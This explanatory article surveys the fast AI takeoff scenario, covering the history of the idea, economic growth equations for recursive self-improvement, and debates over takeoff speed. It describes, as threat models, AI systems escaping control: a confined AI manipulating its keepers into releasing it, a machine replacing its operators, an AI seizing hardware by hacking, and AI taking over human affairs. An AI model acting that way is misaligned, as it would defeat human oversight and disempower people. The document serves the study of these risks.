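# Fast AI takeoff: how an intelligence explosion could put AI in charge, and where that would leave humans

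## What does the scenario claim, and where does it come from?

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, far surpasses human ability within hours, months or a few years, and then comes to dominate human affairs. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly as speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. The companies that build AI now take the idea seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) urged governments to prepare for the middle part of the scenario, and its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

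The scenario consists of five claims, and nobody has to accept or reject them as a package:

1. Developers build *general AI* (often called AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work.
2. AI systems take over AI research. This sets up *recursive self-improvement*: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Humans may still take part.
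3. Progress explodes. An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It would lead to *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.
4. The resulting systems gain control of human affairs that humans cannot take back, which is an *AI takeover*.
5. Humans end up somewhere between *partnership*, in which they keep a real share in decisions alongside more capable AI, and *subjugation*, in which they live on under AI control without a say, as animals live under human control.

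Partnership doesn't quite fit the word "takeover", because humans who still have a real share in decisions have given up only some of their control. The broader term for what humans risk is *disempowerment*, which means they can no longer shape their own future, whether or not anything harms them. Some writers also expect extinction, which is beyond the end of this range.

### How the claims come apart

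General AI could exist while humans went on doing AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to automate research from actually automating it. AI might match human researchers at equal cost, and slow adoption or regulation could still keep humans in the job. The acceleration could also begin before anyone had built general AI. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is mainly digital, success in it is easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

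Automating AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a vast workforce of AI researchers might only keep progress from slowing. A shortage of computing power or data could also hold them back. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might rapidly get better at the narrow tasks of AI research without getting much better at the broad range of work that matters to the economy.

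Even if an intelligence explosion happens, AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, as Chan and colleagues point out. Even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments and supply chains. A state or company that controlled the best AI might also overpower everyone else, leaving a few humans in charge. Chan and colleagues treat that as a separate danger from losing control of the AI.

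Control could also pass to machines without any self-improvement or intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject that Luke Muehlhauser posted under his forum name, quotes a 1966 argument by an author named Cade. Cade argued that a nation that had paid for a superhuman machine would want its advice on major policy. Restricting the machine's information would make the advice worse, and lifting the restrictions would in effect surrender the government to the machine. Rival nations would then have to do the same or be dominated by those that had.

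An AI takeover could leave humans in different positions, depending in large part on *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what humans intend or value.

Sceptics such as Shermer (2017) object that doomsday scenarios of this sort need a long series of conditions to come true, and that a failure at any point stops the catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities gives this objection some support. If each of the first four claims had an 80% chance given the ones before it (figures chosen only for illustration), all four would have about a 41% chance of coming true. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, takes nearly the opposite view. They compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about in several different ways, and cite psychological research showing that people underestimate the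 likelihood of such outcomes.

Both points seem right, but they apply to different claims. General AI could come from many technical approaches, so the failure of one is only weak evidence against the rest. But steeply diminishing returns in AI research would be a problem for nearly all of these approaches.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The fear of machine supremacy is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The idea of a threshold came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1949 that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it could build something more complex than themselves. He said this process could become "explosive", but he was thinking about self-reproduction and had no theory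 of machines that outthink people.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (quoted by lukeprog). He also said that year that even if humans kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). He did not rely on machines designing better machines in either passage.

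That step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1959, Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The most quoted version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

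Everything up to the word "unquestionably" follows from Good's definition, but the explosion does not. A machine that can design a better machine might need a year to do it, its successor two years for the next improvement, and the one after that four. The machines would keep improving forever, but more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism in economic terms, arguing that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find or if something other than intelligence limits the pace of progress.

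Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because the instructions for controlling the machine are supposed to come from the machine, so it has to be cooperative before anyone knows how to make it so. Good nevertheless wanted it built. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought someone would probably do so within the twentieth century, though no one did. By 1970 he also no longer trusted Turing's power switch as a safeguard. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

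Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known name, the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which existing models of the future stop working because something smarter than humans is driving events. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between humans and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

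Vinge's main addition was to argue that humans could not keep such a thing as a tool. He thought competition would defeat any ban, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought physical confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have more than eleven days to think for each second the masters experience, and could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge considered greater speed only the weak form of superhuman intelligence. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and he suspected that the gap between our minds and a qualitatively better one would be similar.

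He also considered that none of this might happen. If the brain's hardware turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if machine minds were impossible, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, as Good's loop requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, shifted attention to the self-improvement loop itself. He popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may well have coined it, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace it to his work on "seed AI", a system that improves its own capacity to improve as well as its performance on assigned tasks. Good had imagined a machine designing its successor, whereas Yudkowsky's version allowed a single system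 to rework itself. People have since used the phrase loosely. Some definitions include almost any technology that helps to make its own next version, while others include only technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

The Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky founded, also argued that AI could threaten humans without resenting them, because human survival takes scarce resources that AI systems may have other uses for. The most famous illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is retold by Shermer. An AI designed to make paperclips uses up its raw materials and then turns to whatever atoms are within reach, including those in human bodies. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the scattered arguments into a more systematic theory. It covered how long a takeoff might last and when the leading project would gain a decisive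 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition.

### The length of a takeoff and the meaning of "explosion"

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It does not include the years it takes to reach human level. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. The claim that AI might race past humans "in hours or years" covers both fast and moderate takeoffs. A legislature could pass a law during a takeoff that lasts a few years, but most of its members would not hear about one that lasts a few hours until it was over.

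In his lecture notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a "hard" takeoff, perhaps shorter than 100 hours and without obvious precursors, from a "soft" one that takes years. The hard takeoff fits Bostrom's fast class, but the soft one mostly fits his moderate class rather than his slow one. Bostrom's classes also leave a gap, since a three-week takeoff is neither fast nor moderate.

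The length of a takeoff is different from the speed of progress during it. If superintelligence is five years beyond human-level AI at today's pace of research, and automation makes research ten times faster, the takeoff lasts six months. This is an intelligence explosion, because years of progress happen in months, but the takeoff is still only moderate. For the takeoff to last one day, research would have to run about 1,800 times faster than it does now.

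"Intelligence explosion" currently has two meanings, which appear in two papers from September 2026. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This second meaning describes how certain growth equations behave. If the first doubling of some quantity takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call the point where the quantity becomes infinite a *mathematical singularity*. It is a feature of the model. In reality, as Chan and colleagues observe, researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, so nothing becomes infinite.

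The choice of meaning changes what counts as a refutation. Physical limits rule out an explosion in the infinite sense. In the other sense, they only guarantee that the explosion ends at some point, possibly after AI has far surpassed human ability. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a case between ordinary progress and infinite growth, in which AI speeds up AI progress even if human labour and training compute stop growing. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. It would not be sufficient, because an acceleration can sustain itself and still be too weak to compress years of progress into months. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning that Chan and colleagues give it.

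## How could AI that does AI research speed itself up?

Most recent work on recursive self-improvement focuses on a loop in which AI improves only software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues count training data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research as software. A developer can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

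### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company owns an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. The system proposes a change, perhaps a new source of training data or a different structure for the network. It writes the code and runs small experiments to test whether the change helps. If it does, the system includes the change in the training run for a successor. The company then replaces the old system with the successor, which proposes further changes. Some improvements don't need a new training run. The company can immediately use a cheaper method of running an existing model, or better "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide a job into steps.

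Each round of AI research can improve AI in two ways. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, calls them efficiency improvements and capability improvements. After an efficiency improvement, AI does the same work with less computing power, so the company can run more copies on the same chips. After a capability improvement, AI does work that earlier systems did worse or couldn't do at all. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement, while its move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about capability. The two overlap, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train can spend the savings on a larger and more capable system.

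An AI system is in such a loop only if its gains make it better at producing further gains. Repeated optimisation alone is not enough. For example, a chess program that improves by playing against itself gets no better at writing chess programs. Wen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet been peer-reviewed. According to the survey, some systems have become better at improving themselves in limited settings, but no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

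### A workforce of millions

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a very large number of copies at once. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

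Chan and colleagues estimate how many top human researchers such copies could match. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a company can generate in a day by the number that correspond to one human researcher's daily work. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. For a researcher's daily work, Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens, which is about the average that models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the tokens per researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

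The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The results depend heavily on how tokens are converted into work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so if a model's tokens do as much work as a person's, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

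OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people with these systems, because there are tasks that AI can't do however much computing power it gets. The estimate by Chan and colleagues assumes that AI reaches the level of an expert researcher and costs about as much to run as it does today. The assumption about cost could easily be wrong at first. Forethought points out that the first systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency improvements would then bring the cost down. The chips in the estimate are the ones that run OpenAI's products, so if the company used them all for research, it would have no AI service left to sell.

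Still, a few million expert researchers would probably make AI progress much faster than a few thousand do. Forethought's rough guess is that software efficiency, which it thought was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. But that would be a single jump in speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of improvements takes less time than the last, even though the remaining improvements are harder to find.

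Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. At first, one researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes them three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

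### Effort divided by resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes this rule as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, t is time, O is effort and R is resistance.

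At first, the effort to improve AI comes from people. Bostrom expected that effort to increase once AI reached human level, because success would attract investment, and to increase faster still after the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google makes searching 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 0.05% faster.

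Whether all this effort leads to an explosion depends on R. In Benthall's analysis, intelligence grows exponentially if the AI's contribution to O rises in proportion to its intelligence and R stays constant. If R also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases roughly cancel, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. Benthall counts exponential growth as an intelligence explosion, but that definition is too broad, because exponential growth only means growth by the same percentage each year, and the percentage may be small. The percentage rises only if effort grows faster than the resistance to each further percent of improvement.

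Bostrom thought R might be low for AI, partly because a system that reached human level could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy it more hardware. A commenter on the reading-group post replied that developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. That has largely proved true of reading, since developers now train language models on internet text from the start.

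A bigger problem with the rule is that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance, as Benthall complains. Without units, nobody can measure whether R is rising or falling. Economists have a similar rule with terms that people can at least roughly measure.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced this rule in 1995 to explain how research drives technological progress, and people who model AI have since borrowed it. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it, the equation is:

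dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5.

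β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord calls this the "fishing-out effect", because it resembles fishing in a pond where people have already caught the easy fish. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides of the equation by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

The left side is now the percentage growth rate. The right side has the same form as Bostrom's rule: research effort divided by a resistance that rises with A. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. In Jones's theory, technology has still grown exponentially because the population that supplies the researchers has too.

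With AI, better software could supply the extra researchers. Ord follows other recent models in setting AI labour equal to computing power times efficiency, or L = CA. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

C is the computing power available for research, which the model holds constant. How A grows then depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. If the exponent is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, A's growth rate falls over time, and if it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

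The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the *returns to research effort* or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to double research effort again.

From here on, r means the ratio, although Ord's paper uses it for the exponent. The two numbers cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

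Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(λ−β) times as long. The table illustrates this with invented values and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
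| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.07 | 7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The tenth doubling takes less than two months if λ = 0.6 and about eleven months if λ = 0.3.

Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up fairly slowly. After ten doublings, it is only four times as fast as it was at the start. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.87.

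A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before progress slowed substantially.

The equation treats A as rising smoothly, although real successors arrive one at a time, after a delay called the generation time. It also assumes that λ stays the same when the workforce grows from thousands to millions. Phil Trammell questions this in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. He argues that our ability to divide work among millions of virtual researchers, coordinate them and recombine their results may cap progress. If so, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and so would r.

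### More researchers or better ones

The substitution L = CA is most natural if A measures the efficiency of running AI, since halving the cost of each AI researcher lets a company run twice as many. Chan and colleagues would like A to include capability as well, but they admit that nobody knows how to weigh capability against efficiency. If A instead measures training efficiency, doubling it gives the company a more capable system rather than more copies, so the model needs some way to convert ability into headcount. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". The assumption matters because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency.

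Ord's more basic objection is that if A measures efficiency, the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. The number of AI researchers grows rapidly, but each stays as clever as before. Vinge's dog mind running at very high speed is an extreme example of what such a model could miss. Ord still considers the model useful as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that raises its own intelligence, and the best strategy presumably involves improving both efficiency and intelligence. Chan and colleagues also note that if a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, capability gains are worth more than the model implies.

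In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to fix this part of the model. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research work each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

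Efficiency isn't enough if AI can't do every task. Suppose it can do 90% of them and never learns the rest. Even if AI labour becomes almost free, humans still have to do the remaining tenth. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, humans can at best move all their effort to that tenth, so total research output rises at most tenfold. Tadepalli's baseline lets extra work on some tasks partly compensate for too little on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times the original output.

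Greater capability isn't enough on its own either. If AI learns to do more of the tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1%, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the remaining human tasks less of an obstacle. If efficiency rises in proportion to A, η is 1 and the efficiency returns are λ/β, as before. The lower of the two returns determines the outcome, so both have to be above 1.

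In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always remain for humans, but progress can still accelerate if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. Forethought's analysis, by contrast, starts from full automation.

Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to estimate efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and capability returns of 3.45. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so the supply of AI labour looks like a tighter constraint than the range of tasks it can do. The model doesn't cover the computing power that companies need for experiments and training, which could slow progress on its own.

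Tadepalli's model only partly answers Ord's objection. It counts better work on the same task as an efficiency improvement, so an AI that does a task brilliantly is equivalent to one that does it adequately with fewer resources. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable for single tasks than for research as a whole. But if the task is coming up with a new idea, the model still assumes that enough ordinary attempts can replace a brilliant one.

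## Could it happen in hours, or would it take years?

The length of a takeoff depends on how far superintelligence is above human level and on how fast AI research can cover the distance. Nobody knows how to measure the distance, so most of the debate has been about the speed.

### The argument for hours

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a very short takeoff in a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected an AI to leap past everyone else in weeks or hours, which he called "foom," and he expected the leap to be local, meaning that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. The two debated it again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's page on the debate, and the texts later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

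He argued in part that the first AI able to improve itself would have plenty of unused computing power available. Its early code would probably waste much of the hardware it ran on, so better code could make it far more capable almost at once. It could also get more hardware without waiting for new chips to be made, by buying it or breaking into other people's computers.

He also pointed to the speed of machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles. Like Vinge, he imagined a mind that ran a million times faster than ours.

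Yudkowsky's most interesting argument compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design. Evolution produced the difference in a few million years, without any foresight, and the result was a species that builds cities and rockets. Yudkowsky concluded that modest changes to a mind can bring enormous gains in ability. Compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the difference between a dull person and Einstein is tiny, and an AI that was improving quickly would soon cross it. Once the AI's ability fed back into its own design, he thought, progress would either stall or accelerate explosively. Steady progress over many years would need returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

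Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which people make all over the economy and copy from each other. He doubted that intelligence was a single thing that one project could increase. If it is a large collection of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, a self-improving AI would have to out-invent the whole world to get far ahead of it. He also disagreed about the evidence from apes, arguing that humans stand apart mainly because of culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. An AI would arrive in a world that already had language and libraries, so it couldn't make the same leap.

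Hanson also expected fast change. He thought the next great speed-up would come from emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, and that they might make the world economy double every few weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

Hanson's scenario looks less likely than it did in 2008 because, as the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. The case for a takeoff in hours has also weakened. Leading developers now train their systems on some of the largest computer clusters in the world, which leaves less idle hardware for an AI to expand into. Today's AI is also far from thinking a million times faster than people. Forethought's figure for each copy of a leading model is about ten words a second, only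 about one and a half times the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses for human thought. Faster hardware can raise that speed, but for now AI's big advantage is that many copies can run at once, and even a million copies have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument in 2018, added an objection to the comparison with apes. Evolution never favoured skill with technology in chimpanzees. Humans may have shot ahead because natural selection began to favour abilities it had hardly acted on before. AI developers are already working as hard as they can on the abilities that matter for research, so they are less likely to stumble on a huge gain.

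*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days "very unlikely", because computing power is scarce and training a new model takes about three months. It adds that the latest language models are arguably already human-level by the standards of the older discussion, yet superintelligence hasn't followed. A guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, also reports that few people now find an overnight leap plausible.

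### Several years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had taken over AI research, better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from buying more chips, so software would also have to make up for the missing hardware.

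According to 80,000 Hours, three years of progress would turn ten million AI workers into about 270 million, because developers have been able to run more than three times as many copies of a model on the same chips each year. Each worker would also improve by more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate combines guesses about the initial jump in research speed, about r (the returns to research effort) and about how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. For r they used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so in many of their simulations progress begins to slow as soon as the initial jump is over. They based the limits largely on asking people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In a comment under the post, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider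 than they allowed for in the simulations, and that really dramatic explosions therefore deserve more probability, so the 20% looks too low.

Chan and colleagues do a simpler calculation. They average estimates for three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4, though for two of the subfields the 90% interval for r extends below 1. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If full automation began today, the doublings would take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

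The value of λ is strange because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord takes λ to be at most 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, research reaches ten times today's pace after about 23 months. But Chan and colleagues leave out any jump in speed when AI replaces human researchers. If that jump cut the doubling time to one or two months, as Forethought guessed, research would reach that pace within about two to seven months.

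A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes every improvement speeds up the AI researchers immediately. That gives nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, in 17 months. If the researchers got better only at the end of each three-month training run, the same equation would give about an 18-fold improvement after 18 months. The truth is probably in between, since a company can use some improvements without training a new model.

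### How short can each round get?

Ord's paper of August 2026 is largely about this delay, the generation time between one AI system and its successor. Ord proves that when improvements arrive in separate rounds, growth reaches a mathematical singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞, where T₁ is the length of the first round, T₂ of the second, and so on.
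- The AI's ability rises without limit as the number of rounds increases.

If every round of improvement takes at least a minute, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. To reach infinite ability by some date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the time per round to shrink towards zero.

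The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. The first ten years would contain more than 12,000 rounds, the last of them just over 40 minutes long, but there would be no singularity at any date. Larger gains in each round can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, ability grows by an enormous and rapidly rising factor every round, but no singularity occurs because the generation time shrinks slightly too slowly. In another, a singularity occurs even though the gains get smaller and smaller.

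In the standard equation from economics, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. When improvement comes in separate rounds, growth normally keeps accelerating without reaching a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. In the long run this is faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

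A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous without reaching a singularity. The sequence with the 40-minute rounds never reaches one, yet no human institution could keep up with it. Ord also warns that AI might make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. People would then have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

Ord uses an illustration that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Each time computer speed doubles, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

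Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, for a total of 45 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it grows sixteenfold each year.

| Months since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2× | 2× |
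| 36 | 4× | 4× |
| 42 | 8× | 8× |
| 45 | 16× | 16× |
| 48 | infinite | 32× |
| 57 | – | 256× |
| 69 | – | 4,096× |

If a doubling could take no less than one day, the doublings would keep getting shorter until just before the four-year mark, and speed would then double daily. The minimum limits how quickly speed can double but has little effect on when the fast part begins. In every version, the first three years contain only two doublings.

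The example is far too generous as a forecast. As Ord points out, each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and more money than the last. Chip performance also has physical limits.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes the phases an explosion might go through if it can't. Before AI contributes much, ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential, which happens only in this phase. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and levels off. The second exponential phase depends on each round improving AI by a fixed percentage. If each round only added a fixed amount, ability would rise in a straight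 line.

### Three loops with different delays

AI could improve other things besides software. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops, which they expect AI companies to automate in the order shown here. The chances are rough estimates for each loop on its own, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
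| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | Training a new model: about three months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Fitting new technology into factories: months. Printing enough chips: many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build factories and make more chips | Building new factories: years | 80% |

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But printing as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months, judging by how quickly the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has been doubling. Delays also vary a lot within each loop. Ord's examples range from seconds, for a change to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits.

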